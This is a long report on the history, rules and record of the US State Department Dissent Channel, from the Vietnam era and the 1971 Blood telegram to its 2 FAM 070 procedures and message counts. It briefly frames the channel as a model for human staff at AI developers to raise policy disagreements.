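# The State Department Dissent Channel as a model for registering policy disagreement inside AI developers

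## How the State Department came to write down a right to dissent, 1965–1972

The Dissent Channel is the formal way for US State Department employees to tell the Secretary of State that they believe American foreign policy is mistaken. According to *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, US citizens who work for the department or the US Agency for International Development (USAID) may use the channel to object on "substantive issues of policy". The department promises to review the objection at a high level, answer it, and protect its author from punishment.

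The channel developed among Foreign Service officers, the career diplomats who staff embassies and consulates and report to Washington by cable, or official telegram. An objection sent through the channel is called a dissent message, though newspapers often write "dissent cable". It goes to the Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary's policy office, which passes it to a few senior officials and replies to the author.

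The channel is for policy disagreement, meaning the view that a lawful decision is a bad one. A misconduct report is a claim that somebody broke a law or a rule, or committed fraud, waste or abuse. In June 1982 one dissenter urged Washington to withhold recognition and aid from Guatemala's new president, General Efraín Ríos Montt, until he set a date for elections. The dissenter thought recognition hypocritical but never suggested it was illegal. In 1974, by contrast, an officer in Honduras reported misconduct, complaining of "blatantly illegal" requests from Congress, one of which involved smuggling gemstones in the diplomatic pouch.

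The same distinction applies at a company that builds advanced AI. An engineer who thinks the company should test a new model for two more months before releasing it, when neither the law nor company policy requires the extra testing, has a policy disagreement. A colleague who discovers that managers altered the test results they gave to a regulator has misconduct to report. An investigator can settle the colleague's complaint by comparing what the managers did with what the rules required. No such rule exists for the engineer's disagreement, and the people with authority to settle it are usually the ones who made the original decision.

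The State Department did not at first separate policy dissent from other complaints. The Honduras complaint went through the Dissent Channel, according to History News Network's *Department of State's Dissent Channel Revealed*. About 50 of the first 200 messages dealt with general matters such as housing allowances, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2011), the diplomats' professional magazine. The fullest account of the channel's beginnings is *The State Department Dissent Channel*, by Sara Berndt, a department historian, and Holly Holzer, who helped run the office that handles the messages. They know the files well and write sympathetically about the department. According to their account, complaints about fraud and mismanagement moved elsewhere once the department had an inspector general's office, in 1986, and Congress had passed laws to protect whistleblowers. The department's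 rulebook, the Foreign Affairs Manual (FAM), now lists the Dissent Channel and legally protected disclosures separately.

### Caution at home, massaged reports from Saigon

American diplomats of the 1960s had good reason to keep their disagreements to themselves. In the previous decade, under pressure from Senator Joseph McCarthy and his supporters, the department had fired or sidelined hundreds of employees for expressing nonconforming views, sending home unwelcome information, or merely associating with someone who had. Harry Kopp, a former Foreign Service officer, wrote in 2017 that the purge led to a culture of self-censorship that outlasted McCarthy. President Kennedy told Congress in January 1961 that his administration recognised the value of "dissent and daring". Three months later, an editorial in the diplomats' magazine said that officers still had to choose between adjusting their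 reports to suit the mood of the times, reporting honestly and risking their careers, and resigning.

In Vietnam this caution affected the facts that reached Washington. Lars Hydle, a young officer at the Saigon embassy in 1967, recalled that his section "continually massaged" its reports to make the South Vietnamese government look less bad than it was. His superiors warned that someone might leak a negative report to the press. Kopp points out that the policy backfired. According to the journalist David Halberstam, officers who could not get candid reports through official channels took them to reporters like him.

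The State Department's *Dissent Message* of September 1974 gives a more detailed account from a few years later. The officer who wrote it, by then at the embassy in Belgrade, had just spent six months as a political reporting officer at two consulates in Vietnam. One of the officer's reports covered an international inquiry into the mortaring of a school at Cai Lay, which ended abruptly because of a demonstration. The officer strongly suspected that local South Vietnamese officials had permitted or even planned the demonstration. The embassy in Saigon deleted that passage before sending the report on, and some weeks later cabled Washington that the South Vietnamese had spared no effort to make the inquiry succeed. Another time, the officer had to describe a division-sized South Vietnamese attack as "intensified action". In the officer's experience, senior officers took optimistic appraisals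 at face value but demanded careful documentation of anything unfavourable. These events happened after the Dissent Channel was founded, so they cannot explain why it was created, but they match what Hydle remembered from 1967 closely enough to suggest a settled practice.

The Service also lost many officers during the war. Between 1965 and 1975, 39 Foreign Service officers were killed in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. A retired officer quoted by Kopp says that 266 officers resigned in 1968 alone, four-fifths of them junior. George Ball, the department's second-ranking official and the best-known internal opponent of escalation, had left in 1966. The historian Hannah Gurman, writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2011), calls the period the worst crisis of legitimacy in the history of American foreign relations, because diplomats as well as the public had stopped trusting policymakers.

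Secretary of State Dean Rusk defended the war in public, but in 1967 he gave the younger officers an outlet by granting official status to the Open Forum, a volunteer body. Its mandate, quoted in Government Executive's *Decades of Dissent* (2003), was to bring "new or alternative policy recommendations" to senior officials. The State Department's *The Secretary's Open Forum*, a web page from about 2000, focuses on the speakers the Forum invited. Also in 1967, reformers took over the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the diplomats' professional association. But an officer who objected to a specific policy still had no procedure for getting the objection read.

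### The Cambodia statement

At the end of April 1970, President Richard Nixon sent American troops into Cambodia. Only a small circle in Washington had known of the plan, according to the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), which records diplomats' oral histories. State Department employees wrote to Rusk's successor, William Rogers, to protest. Somebody leaked the protest while it was circulating for signatures, and Nixon telephoned U. Alexis Johnson, a senior career diplomat at the department, in the middle of the night to demand that he fire the signers at once. According to Kopp, Nixon said "fire the sons of bitches". Johnson later said that he had put Nixon off, and the signers kept their jobs.

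Accounts differ on when this happened and how many people signed. Berndt and Holzer date the letter to November 1970 and say more than 50 people signed it, all Foreign Service officers. The journalist Kai Bird writes in *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (1984) that 50 junior officers signed on the eve of the invasion. Gurman's article gives the number as 20 officers, and Kopp gives it as about 250 employees, 50 of them Foreign Service officers.

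The Foreign Service Journal (1970) reported in its June issue that several groups had written to Rogers about Cambodia and that one of these letters had become public. It also printed a letter about the affair that AFSA's board had sent to Nixon on 11 May, so the protest took place in the spring and the November date is wrong. The department's reform commission reported in November, and someone may have confused the two events in their notes.

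The number 250 appears in a letter that the FBI (1970) sent to Nixon, also on 11 May. Citing "extremely sensitive sources", the letter described a private conversation in which Averell Harriman, the veteran ambassador, asked another diplomat, William Sullivan, whether he was among the 250 people who had signed. Sullivan said he was not. Harriman's remark is hearsay, but it was made within days of the event. According to Kopp, about 250 employees signed, and about 50 of them were Foreign Service officers, which would reconcile the two figures. No evidence from 1970 supports the figure of 20, which may come from confusion with a famous telegram that 20 people signed in Dacca a year later.

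The FBI's letter also shows how closely the White House was following the dissenters. In it, the FBI told Nixon that the signers planned to meet at Harriman's house on 17 May.

AFSA responded nervously. Its board wrote to assure the president that once he had decided on a policy, the Foreign Service owed him "complete support in its implementation". Some members thought the letter uncalled for, since nobody had questioned their loyalty, and felt that the board had in effect repudiated the signers. In the same editorial, though, the board asked for more "reasoned and responsible dissenting views within the decision-making system", and hoped that a reform programme then under way would provide a way to express them.

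### A right without a procedure

William Macomber, the department's chief administrator, had launched that programme, "Diplomacy for the 70's", in January 1970, more than three months before the Cambodia operation. Thirteen task forces of career staff worked through the spring and summer and in November delivered a 610-page volume with more than 500 recommendations. The seventh task force, assigned to consider the "stimulation of creativity", found that employees lacked adequate ways to get policy ideas to the top, that officers felt unheard on Vietnam and that some feared reprisals if they spoke up. It concluded that the department needed a new channel for "adversary" views.

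In a July 1971 progress report, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the reforms, Macomber described them as practical measures to change "attitudes and practices" within a structure he considered basically sound. He announced many of them in a series of Management Reform Bulletins. In the ninth, dated 23 February 1971, he told officers who could not concur in a report or recommendation that they were "free to submit a dissenting statement without fear of pressure or penalty".

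This is the founding text of the right to dissent, though it does not use the term "Dissent Channel". The new section of the Foreign Affairs Manual that accompanied it, "Policy of Openness in Post Management", did not specify who could dissent, to whom they should address the dissent, or what the recipient had to do. The title and wording suggest that the drafters were thinking mainly of an embassy officer who wanted to attach a disagreement to a report that colleagues were sending home. Six weeks later, a group of officers interpreted the right much more broadly.

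### The Blood telegram

In March 1971 Pakistan's army began killing Bengalis in East Pakistan (now Bangladesh) to crush a movement for self-rule. Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dacca (now Dhaka), sent cable after cable urging Washington to condemn the atrocities, but Washington ignored them. Neither Blood nor Secretary Rogers knew that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was using Pakistan's government as a go-between in his secret approach to China.

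On 6 April members of Blood's staff sent a protest of their own. The *Telegram From the Consulate General in Dacca to the Department of State* begins with a reference to the "task force proposals on 'openness' in the Foreign Service". Aware of these reforms, the signers considered it their duty to register strong dissent. They accused their government of failing to denounce atrocities and the suppression of democracy, and of "bending over backwards to placate" the Pakistani authorities. They used the word genocide, and wrote that many would see "moral bankruptcy" in the American position. They did not allege that any American official had broken a law. Theirs was purely a policy disagreement, which shows that such disagreements can concern matters as grave as mass killing.

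In a note at the end, Blood defended his officers' right to dissent and authorised a telegram because the consulate had no other means of communication. He shared their views but thought it improper to sign while he was in charge of the post. He also appealed to American interests, arguing that the Bengalis would probably win and set up an independent Bangladesh, and that it would be foolish to lose their good will by backing "the likely loser". India entered the war in December, Pakistan's forces quickly surrendered, and Bangladesh became a state.

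Accounts of the telegram, like those of the Cambodia statement, differ on the number of signers, but in this case the document is available. It has 20 names, from the consulate and the local offices of USAID and the US Information Service. Nine South Asia specialists in Washington wrote to Rogers in support the same day, which explains why ADST's *Our Government Has Evidenced Moral Bankruptcy* (2014) counts 29 colleagues of Blood's. Berndt and Holzer mention seven staff at the consulate. That number may come from the Washington supporters, seven of whom worked in the department's Near East bureau.

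The department answered within a day, faster than it has answered many dissents since, but American policy did not change. In a reply that Rogers approved, Assistant Secretary Joseph Sisco cited conflicting reports about the atrocities and maintained that the department had not been silent. He listed its public statements since 26 March, none of which addressed the atrocities that the consulate in Dacca had reported.

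Kissinger believed the officers had written the telegram to leak it, and in his memoirs he suggested that they gave it a low security classification so that it would circulate widely. According to Kissinger, Rogers called it "outrageous" that diplomats were writing petitions instead of reports. The administration recalled Blood to Washington. He never became an ambassador, a disappointment he discussed in an oral history interview with ADST (1989). Robert Silverman wrote in *President's Views*, his column as head of AFSA, that Blood knew backing his staff would derail his career.

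Nixon may have decided to remove Blood before the dissent telegram was sent, although writers usually present the recall as punishment for it. *1971 tapes US refused to condemn Pakistan* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, quotes a transcript dated 28 March 1971 in which Kissinger tells Nixon that the consul in Dacca wants a public condemnation of Pakistan. New Kerala's *Nixon-Kissinger Tapes Reveal US Ignored 1971 Pakistan "Genocide" Warnings* gives Nixon's reply: "now remove him. I want him out of the job". Both outlets describe the consul's message as a dissent cable, but 28 March was nine days before the staff's telegram. If the date on the transcript is right, Nixon wanted Blood gone because of his ordinary reporting, and the dissent at most confirmed the decision. In one respect, that would reflect worse on the department's promise of openness, because protection for dissent messages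 would not have covered a consul general's ordinary reporting.

Later in 1971, AFSA gave Blood its award for constructive dissent. Rogers presided at the ceremony, and Blood said of him, "I think he was a little embarrassed."

### From "in-house" to a duty to answer

By autumn the department had a declared right to dissent and one spectacular example of its use, but still no procedure for exercising it. In September the Foreign Service Journal (1971) published the view that officers had ways to dissent within the system but that these "need improving".

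The department sent posts its first instructions on 4 November 1971, in cable 201473. It told employees how to submit a dissenting opinion and stressed that all dissent should remain "at least in the first instance, in-house". The chair of the Open Forum objected that the instructions obliged dissenters to keep quiet but did not oblige the department to act on what they wrote. The Forum asked for three additions: an office responsible for dissents, distribution to a small group of senior officials, and a response to each dissent's recommendations.

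The Forum got much of what it had asked for. According to the department's newsletter for May, on 8 April 1972 the department officially created the Dissent Channel, set out how to submit a message, and made the Policy Planning Staff responsible for acting on messages. The staff still has that job. A duty to act on a message is much weaker than a duty to accept it, but the Forum had not asked for a binding ruling on who was right.

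Writers date the channel differently because four documents or decisions could each reasonably count as its founding. The Congressional Research Service and Gurman both say 1971, when the department wrote the right into its manual. Berndt and Holzer treat that year's bulletin as a precursor and date the official founding to April 1972. Others trace the channel to Rusk. In 2016 a department spokesperson told reporters that it had existed "since Secretary of State Dean Rusk was in office in 1971", but by 1971 Rusk had left office and was teaching law in Georgia. Diane Marie Amann, in *Dean Rusk and the dissent channel*, traced the credit to a memorial in the department's publication after Rusk's death, which named him as founder of both the Open Forum and the Dissent Channel, though he founded only the Forum. For most purposes, 1971 is a fair date for the right to dissent and 1972 for the procedures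 for using it.

Which message counts as the first dissent depends on the same choice. Kopp writes that the Dacca officers used the Dissent Channel, but the channel did not yet exist when they sent their telegram in April 1971. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, more carefully describes the telegram as one of the first dissent cables. Bird names a different message as the first, in which the diplomat Jack Perry protested against the bombing of North Vietnam. He dates it both to Christmas 1972 and to the eve of Nixon's May 1972 summit with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, so at least one of the dates is wrong.

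A third candidate, the National Security Archive's *Some Adjustment of U.S. Policy in the South Asian Crisis* (1971), has a better claim than either. This message was sent from New Delhi on 15 December 1971, some six weeks after the first instructions went out, and the department replied on 10 January 1972. Bird counted no messages in 1971 and four in 1972, while Berndt and Holzer count five for the two years together. Adding the New Delhi message to Bird's four would give the same total of five, and would mean that the department's own tally leaves out the Blood telegram.

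### Better policy or fewer leaks

Throughout this period, reformers wanted policymakers in Washington to hear arguments they were missing, and officials wanted diplomats to stop taking their arguments to the newspapers.

The reformers' motive clearly predates Cambodia. Rusk recognised the Open Forum three years earlier, Rogers endorsed "well thought out dissent" in 1969, and Macomber's task forces were already at work when the Cambodia statement leaked. The task force that proposed a new channel wrote about creativity and about officers whom nobody was listening to. The same language stayed in the manual for decades, and the State Department (1998) still justified the Policy Planning Staff's role by its mandate "to stimulate innovation and creativity".

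The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the White House's troubles with the department shows that Nixon and his aides were alarmed about leaks. On 4 December 1970 Nixon told his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, that the Foreign Service had been "taking on" the president and leaking since Cambodia, and that "from now on, it's us or them". Three days later Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, sent Nixon a 23-page account of more than 70 press leaks. Haig saw in them "a consistent pattern of dissent", treating leaking and disagreeing as one offence. Nixon's remedy was to fire people and tell the department nothing, and none of these men proposed a channel for dissent.

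The evidence linking the channel itself to leaks comes from the instructions of November 1971, in which the department insisted on keeping dissent in-house. On 21 November, less than three weeks after the cable went out, the *New York Times* ran a story suggesting that the department had designed the channel to curb leaks. Kopp, who is sympathetic to the channel, agrees that its purpose was to keep dissent out of the press, and he holds that the Cambodia statement led the department to create it. The second claim seems too strong, because Macomber had started the reform programme three months before the statement. A fair reading is that the reform programme produced the right to dissent and that the fear of leaks did much to shape the channel. Gurman goes further than Kopp and treats the whole channel as a way of defusing dissent.

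The motives need not conflict. In October 1974 leaders of the Open Forum made this case to Kissinger, by then Secretary of State, who had complained to them about leaks. *Leaks and the Lack of Consensus*, by Smith, Quinn and Vogelgesang, argued that officers leaked because they were frustrated with closed and secretive decision-making or saw no other way to influence policy. Including fewer people in decisions would only deepen the mistrust. "Officers who have a chance to participate are not likely to leak information," they wrote, "even if they disagree with the decisions made." They offered no figures to support this, and Kenneth Quinn appended a note dissociating himself from everything except two of the recommendations. But if they were right, even a Secretary who cares only about secrecy has a reason to take dissent seriously.

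Kopp thinks that the Dissent Channel, had it existed in April 1970, "would not have contained the Cambodia statement", the protest that started the dispute. The department designed the channel for an individual officer who had lost an argument internally and wanted a hearing from more senior officials. The statement's 250 signers were responding to an invasion that almost nobody in the department had been allowed to argue about. In the same weeks, National Guardsmen shot four student protesters dead at Kent State University, and people demonstrated in more than 200 American cities and towns.

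## The rules of the channel and what they protect

Section 2 FAM 070 of the Foreign Affairs Manual contains the rules for the Dissent Channel. The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), the 25 April edition of that section, lays out the procedure step by step. In 2017 the Congressional Research Service described the same deadlines, responsible offices and ban on reprisal. The State Department's *Post Organization* (2026), a neighbouring chapter of the manual, still refers staff to 2 FAM 070 and repeats the promise of February 1971, with "officers" changed to "persons". Smaller details of the procedure may have changed since 1998 without appearing in either later document.

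Suppose an economic officer at an American embassy thinks new sanctions will strengthen the government Washington wants to weaken. The ambassador disagrees and will not report the officer's view. What can the officer do?

### Who may write, and about what

In 1998 the channel was open to US citizens employed by the State Department, USAID and two smaller agencies, which dealt with information programmes and arms control. The State Department later absorbed the two smaller agencies, and by 2017 only State and USAID employees were eligible. Civil servants in Washington have the same access as diplomats abroad, and so do retirees whom the department has rehired. Contractors, other retirees and anyone who is not a US citizen may not use the channel. The citizenship rule matters most at embassies, because many locally employed staff are citizens of the country where they work. The Congressional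 Research Service counted 50,400 locally employed staff in 2017, about twice the number of Foreign Service and Civil Service employees combined.

The economic officer is eligible to use the channel, and the subject qualifies as one of the "substantive foreign policy matters" for which the department reserves it. Berndt and Holzer found that dissenters generally want one of three things. Some want the department to change a policy or its goal. Others accept the goal but think the department is pursuing it too forcefully or too weakly. The rest know or suspect that senior leaders have made a decision, and want them to reconsider it before acting.

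The 1998 rules exclude management and personnel questions unless they bear significantly on policy. They direct complaints about lawbreaking, mismanagement, fraud, waste or abuse to the department's inspector general. They also exclude challenges to the classification of documents. The department had once been less strict about this. In March 1973 it replied to a dissent message on a closely related subject, its controls on unclassified papers and on papers marked "Limited Official Use".

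AFSA gave its members fuller directions in The Foreign Service Journal's *AFSA on Dissent* (2021). Members could take suspected malfeasance to the inspector general and seriously deficient personnel practices to the director general, who runs the personnel system. Those who knew of illegal activity could become whistleblowers, protected by federal law. These directions don't cover an employee who thinks a lawful management decision is foolish. A contribution to The Foreign Service Journal (2021) proposed a second dissent channel for administrative issues, to help staff who had run into bureaucratic dead ends.

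Some objections belong in both categories. If the economic officer also believed that the sanctions broke a statute, the legal claim would go to the inspector general, and the argument about the sanctions' effects would go to the Dissent Channel. The 1998 rules contain no procedure for dividing such a complaint or coordinating the two replies.

### Ordinary channels first

The officer must first try to raise the argument through ordinary means. The department intends the channel for views that employees cannot communicate "in a full and timely manner" through regular procedures, and it asks employees and supervisors to make every effort to use those procedures. Dissenters should make sure that "other channels are not available to them". Berndt and Holzer also describe the channel as a last resort, but they allow an exception when time is short.

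Under the State Department's rules for clearing documents, an office in Washington that wants to take an action another office opposes must first try to settle the objection informally. If that fails, it must take the proposal to an official senior to both offices and show that official the objecting office's memorandum before a decision is made. The objecting office may also put its case to the official directly. This procedure serves offices that already have a say in the matter, but it does little for an officer whose own superiors disagree.

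A strict reading of the last-resort rule could defeat the channel's purpose, since an ambassador can nearly always claim to be willing to listen. The 1998 rules guard against this by leaving the judgment to the Policy Planning Staff in Washington. Employees can ask the staff in confidence whether a message qualifies, and the staff may reject one that does not meet the criteria. The same office therefore screens messages and answers them, and the rules do not state a way to contest a rejection.

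### From the embassy to the Secretary

The officer writes the dissent as a telegram or memorandum. The department encourages officers to show the text to a supervisor but does not require it. The message also does not need clearance, the approval that other offices must ordinarily give before a document goes out. When someone at an embassy or consulate presents a dissent message, the head of the post or a designated subordinate must authorise its prompt transmission, whatever they think of it. Blood did roughly this in Dacca in 1971. Heads of post must also circulate the rules and make sure eligible staff know about them.

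An ambassador has no authority to block a Dissent Channel telegram but will often know that it exists. An officer who wants to keep the message from the ambassador might prefer a memorandum, which is addressed to the director of Policy Planning in the department's sample format. The 1998 rules permit both forms and do not reserve the memorandum for staff in Washington.

The subject line of a dissent telegram must begin with the words "Dissent Channel", and the author may not add any of the department's other distribution labels. A mislabelled message may arrive late, go to the wrong people or lose its confidentiality.

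Dissent Channel messages identify their authors, although newspapers often call the channel anonymous. In the department's sample formats, the first paragraph gives the author's name and post. The Policy Planning Staff must immediately send copies of each message to five officials: the Secretary, the deputy secretary, the chair of the Open Forum, the executive secretary, and the under secretary for political affairs. If the author works for another eligible agency, the head of that agency also gets a copy. The Congressional Research Service's 2017 list of recipients omitted the executive secretary, who manages the flow of paper to the Secretary, but perhaps only because its briefing was short.

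After considering the message's sensitivity and the author's wishes, the director of Policy Planning may send it to other senior officials for their information or for help with the reply. The department was already doing this when it acknowledged the 1973 dissent about document controls and told the author that copies had gone to the legal adviser and the assistant secretary for public affairs. By 2017 authors could ask the staff to narrow or widen the distribution. Salman Ahmed, then director of Policy Planning, told The Foreign Service Journal (2022) that authors could choose to have their identity protected. This limits how many people learn the name, but the economic officer should still assume that the most senior people in the department will know who wrote the message.

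The rules neither provide for nor forbid messages with many signers. The Foreign Service Journal (2017) describes the channel as intended for individual employees engaged with an issue. The department can keep its promise of confidentiality much more easily for one author than for the nearly 1,000 employees who reportedly signed the message about President Trump's travel ban in 2017.

### Two days, then six to twelve weeks

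The director of Policy Planning must acknowledge the message within two working days and provide a substantive reply "normally within 30-60 working days", or six to twelve weeks. The 1973 acknowledgement had promised a reply as soon as possible, so the later rule gives authors a firmer deadline. The commitment is still loose, because "normally" allows for exceptions and the department does not define "substantive" or set a penalty for a late reply.

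The Policy Planning Staff drafts the reply and must clear it with the chair of the Open Forum. The director may also clear it with other senior officials. In the sanctions case, these would probably include the officials who run the sanctions, since they know the most about them. Their input should make the reply better informed, but it also means the people defending the policy may help decide how the department answers the criticism.

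The 1998 rules require the staff to send the Secretary a copy of each dissent, but nothing requires the Secretary to read it. According to Ahmed, Secretary Antony Blinken personally reviewed each dissent and each reply, and asked for updates when the department had promised to do something. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) also said that the Secretary read every message. A successor could stop doing this without changing the manual.

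Ahmed gave the Journal an unusually direct account of what happened to recent messages. The department had received more than a dozen in the previous year, and Ahmed said that each recommendation got a full hearing. By Ahmed's account, some messages made leaders more confident in changes they were already considering, some prompted a second look at a policy, and in other cases leaders disagreed and explained why in the reply. The Journal had asked for examples of messages that changed policy, but Ahmed described only types of outcome and named no specific case. Confidentiality may explain that, but readers still have to take the word of the official responsible for the replies.

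A dissent message does not suspend the policy it criticises, so the sanctions stay in force while the officer waits, and the officer must keep carrying them out. The State Department tells prospective recruits that employees must publicly defend US policy despite their personal reservations, and that those who cannot may consider other options, including resignation. The officer might therefore spend those weeks defending the sanctions to local businesses.

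### Protection from reprisal

The 1998 rules prohibit penalizing anyone for using the channel or discouraging anyone from using it. An employee may complain to the inspector general about pressure, a deliberate delay in sending the message, a hostile comment in an evaluation, or disclosure to someone who had no right to know. Copies of the complaint go to the director of Policy Planning, who informs the under secretary for management and the chair of the Open Forum. The inspector general consults the director, investigates if the complaint warrants it, and recommends action to senior officials. The department may reprimand, suspend or dismiss offenders, and civil or, in rare cases, criminal penalties may follow.

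The most specific protection covers the annual evaluation, which strongly affects a diplomat's chances of promotion. A supervisor may not refer negatively to an employee's use of the channel, even indirectly, or base an adverse evaluation on the judgments in a dissent message. An employee who receives such comments may file a grievance. The supervisor may still praise the employee for dissenting well.

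This protection works best when a supervisor records the grudge in writing. If the economic officer's next posting is a poor one, nobody needs to mention the dissent, and there may be other plausible reasons for the decision. Blood's recall shows how hard it is to separate motives, even with transcripts of the president's conversations. A general evaluation standard could also hide a supervisor's motive. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) warned of standards based on "fidelity", under which a supervisor could mark down a known dissenter without mentioning the dissent message.

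The inspector general can establish that a reprisal took place, but senior officials decide what to do about it. They also have more discretion over penalties than before. According to The Foreign Service Journal's *FAM Changes* (2026), the department has dropped the standard of "like penalties for similar actions" from its disciplinary rules. AFSA concluded that the department no longer follows long-established guidelines in discipline cases. The change applies to discipline in general, and AFSA did not link it to the Dissent Channel, but it could make penalties for reprisal less predictable.

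### Confidentiality protects the department too

The 1998 rules forbid anyone to share an author's identity or the contents of a message outside the authorised distribution. This protects the author from hostile colleagues. It also keeps embarrassing arguments away from reporters, which was one of the department's aims in 1971. Officials who improperly disclose a message face the same range of discipline as those who retaliate. The ban has no exception for authors, so as written, the economic officer could be punished for giving the message to a newspaper.

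Congress has set one limit on this secrecy. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title provides that the section containing the right to dissent does not authorise the department to withhold information from Congress or to act against a Foreign Service member who gives it information. But the department does not routinely send dissent messages to Congress, and the Congressional Research Service noted a concern that wider access might discourage people from writing them.

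The State Department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026), revised that September, also distinguishes internal from public dissent. Employees who want to publish something about current foreign policy, even as private citizens, must submit it for review. The department allows itself two working days to review a social media post, 15 for an ordinary article and 30 for a book. The policy exempts views that employees express through the department's "internal dissent channel". The economic officer can therefore send the Secretary a blunt criticism of the sanctions without anyone's approval, but must submit even a mild version for review before posting it online.

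Confidentiality is weakest before a message enters the channel. In January 2021 employees wrote two messages objecting to the department's response to the attack on the Capitol, and both reached the press before anyone had submitted them. The limits on distribution begin when the Policy Planning Staff receives a message, and by then hundreds of people may have seen a draft that needed many signatures.

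### Who checks the process

Two officials outside the Policy Planning Staff are supposed to make sure the process is followed honestly. The inspector general investigates complaints after something has gone wrong. The chair of the Open Forum is involved throughout, receiving every message, monitoring compliance with the rules and clearing every reply. On paper, the chair could therefore hold back a reply that ignored the economic officer's argument, but has no authority to declare the officer right.

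The Forum has not always been in a strong position to do this. When Condoleezza Rice was Secretary, from 2005 to 2009, the State Department's *About the Open Forum* page listed the Forum under the Policy Planning Staff, the office whose work the Forum's chair was supposed to monitor. In March 2022 *The Foreign Service Journal* asked Ahmed about plans to "revive" the Forum, and Ahmed said the department intended to relaunch it that year. In December 2023 the magazine called the Forum "newly invigorated". This language suggests the Forum had been fairly inactive, and it is unclear who, if anyone, was independently checking replies during that time.

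The Forum's formal status is now uncertain. In the State Department's *Office of the Secretary of State* (2025), the manual's entry for the Open Forum contains only a note, dated 8 April 2025, that the section is "currently under review". The 1998 rules cite the corresponding entry as the source of the chair's monitoring role. The department put the same note on the entries for the Policy Planning Staff, the Foreign Service Grievance Board and the Secretary's own responsibilities, so it was evidently rewriting most of the chapter rather than singling out the Forum. The note does not abolish the Forum, and the 1998 edition of 2 FAM 070 separately gives the chair duties.

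### What the law guarantees

2 FAM 070 cites the Secretary's general authority to manage the department and the Foreign Service as the channel's legal basis. The Foreign Service Act of 1980 provides a second basis, without which a Secretary could abolish the channel as easily as an earlier one created it. Section 105(b)(3) of the Act directs the Secretary to issue whatever regulations are necessary to ensure that members of the Foreign Service can submit reports and recommendations, including through "a separate dissent channel", whether or not they agree with approved policy. The right does not cover a submission whose author knew it was false or wilfully disregarded whether it was true.

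The Act protects the freedom to submit a dissent but leaves nearly everything that happens afterwards to the Secretary. It does not require a reply, set a deadline, name any recipients or mention the Open Forum. A Secretary could probably comply with its wording by providing a mailbox and having someone check it occasionally. The manual adds the procedures that make the channel more than a place to send dissents.

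The Act's wording on reprisal is also weaker for dissenters than for whistleblowers. Under the Act, members must be "free from reprisal" for disclosing what they reasonably believe is evidence of lawbreaking, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a specific danger to public health or safety. The clause on dissent requires only that they be "free to submit" their views. A court might well decide that people are not free to submit a dissent if their superiors can punish them for it. But the explicit ban on reprisal against users of the channel is in the manual, which a Secretary can change.

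The Act and the manual also cover different people. The Act's provision on dissent applies to members of the Foreign Service and applicants, so it doesn't give the department's civil servants a legal right to use the channel. But the Act counts foreign national employees as members of the Service. Read literally, it gives them a right to dissent that the 1998 manual denies them.

The department can revise its manual quickly. By autumn 2026 AFSA had counted 43 substantive changes to the personnel volume since early 2025, all made without officially consulting it, as well as numerous changes elsewhere. AFSA had lost its collective bargaining rights and could no longer negotiate over such revisions. In 2025 The Foreign Service Journal warned that the protections in section 105(b)(3) "may be on the chopping block" too, after the Environmental Protection Agency suspended employees who had dissented.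 Repealing that section would take an act of Congress, but the department could weaken the procedures in 2 FAM 070 on its own.

Even if the department follows every rule, the economic officer is entitled only to a hearing and an answer. The Secretary may find the officer's reasoning excellent and keep the sanctions anyway. No independent judge considers the merits, and the officer cannot appeal the reply. The grievance procedure covers harm to the officer's career, so it cannot reopen the question of sanctions. Some technical agencies require a ruling on a dissent and allow an appeal. The State Department has a reasonable argument for not doing so, since foreign policy involves choices among competing goals that voters expect the president and the Secretary to make. But without a ruling or an appeal, a dissenter has only the quality of the reply as evidence that the department considered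 the objection fairly.

| Feature | Rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | US citizen employees of State and USAID, as of 2017 | Excludes contractors, most retirees and foreign nationals |
| Subject | Substantive foreign policy | Lawful management decisions have no equivalent channel |
| Sending | No clearance needed; posts must transmit promptly | The ambassador may see the message; Policy Planning may reject it |
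| Recipients | The Secretary and a few other senior officials | They learn the author's name, and nothing obliges the Secretary to read the message |
| Reply | Acknowledgement in two working days; substantive reply normally in 30 to 60 | No penalty for lateness; the policy continues in the meantime |
| Confidentiality | Limited distribution, with discipline for improper disclosure | No exception for authors; little protection while a draft circulates |
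| Reprisal | Banned, with inspector general investigations and possible discipline | Hidden motives are hard to prove; senior officials decide on penalties |
| Evaluations | No adverse mention; employees may file a grievance | Does not reach unwritten judgments about assignments |
| Monitoring | The Open Forum chair clears replies | The chair cannot rule on the merits; the Forum's manual entry went under review in April 2025 |
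| Result | High-level review and an answer | No duty to change policy, no independent judge and no appeal |
| Legal basis | The 1980 Act guarantees Foreign Service members the freedom to submit dissent | The Secretary can revise most of the procedure |

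## What the messages achieved and cost, 1973–2003

The State Department's retired files contain 404 dissent messages, according to Berndt and Holzer, who calculate that almost nine a year reached Washington between 1972 and 2017. Many accounts instead give 123, a figure Bird published in November 1984, when the channel was 13 years old. Some present it as the total for the channel's first four decades, but that total must be higher, because the Foreign Service Journal counted 75 messages during Jimmy Carter's four years as president, and its yearly counts for 1994 to 2010 add up to another 106.

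| Period | Messages | Average per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 to November 1984 | 123 | About 9 | Bird |
| 1977–1980 (Carter) | 75 | 19 | The Foreign Service Journal |
| 1981–1992 (Reagan and Bush) | 84 | 7 | The Foreign Service Journal |
| 1994–2003 | 64 | 6 | The Foreign Service Journal |
| 1972–2017 | 404 | Almost 9 | Berndt and Holzer |

The Journal's figures imply a little over 300 messages by the end of 2010, so the department would have had to receive about 90 more in seven years to reach 404. That is plausible, since 14 arrived in 2010 alone, but the files may also include messages missing from the yearly counts.

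The sources also give different totals for 1977, the record year. Bird counted 28 messages, the Journal 30, and Berndt and Holzer 33. Part of the difference may come from Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Melbourne. According to Bird, he sent as many as a dozen messages that year, some of them routine labour reports that his embassy had declined to forward. A clerk could reasonably have counted those reports as dissents or left them out. Whichever total is right, Purcell may have sent more than a third of that year's messages. Even without his messages, the Carter years averaged about 16 a year, more than twice the rate under the next two presidents.

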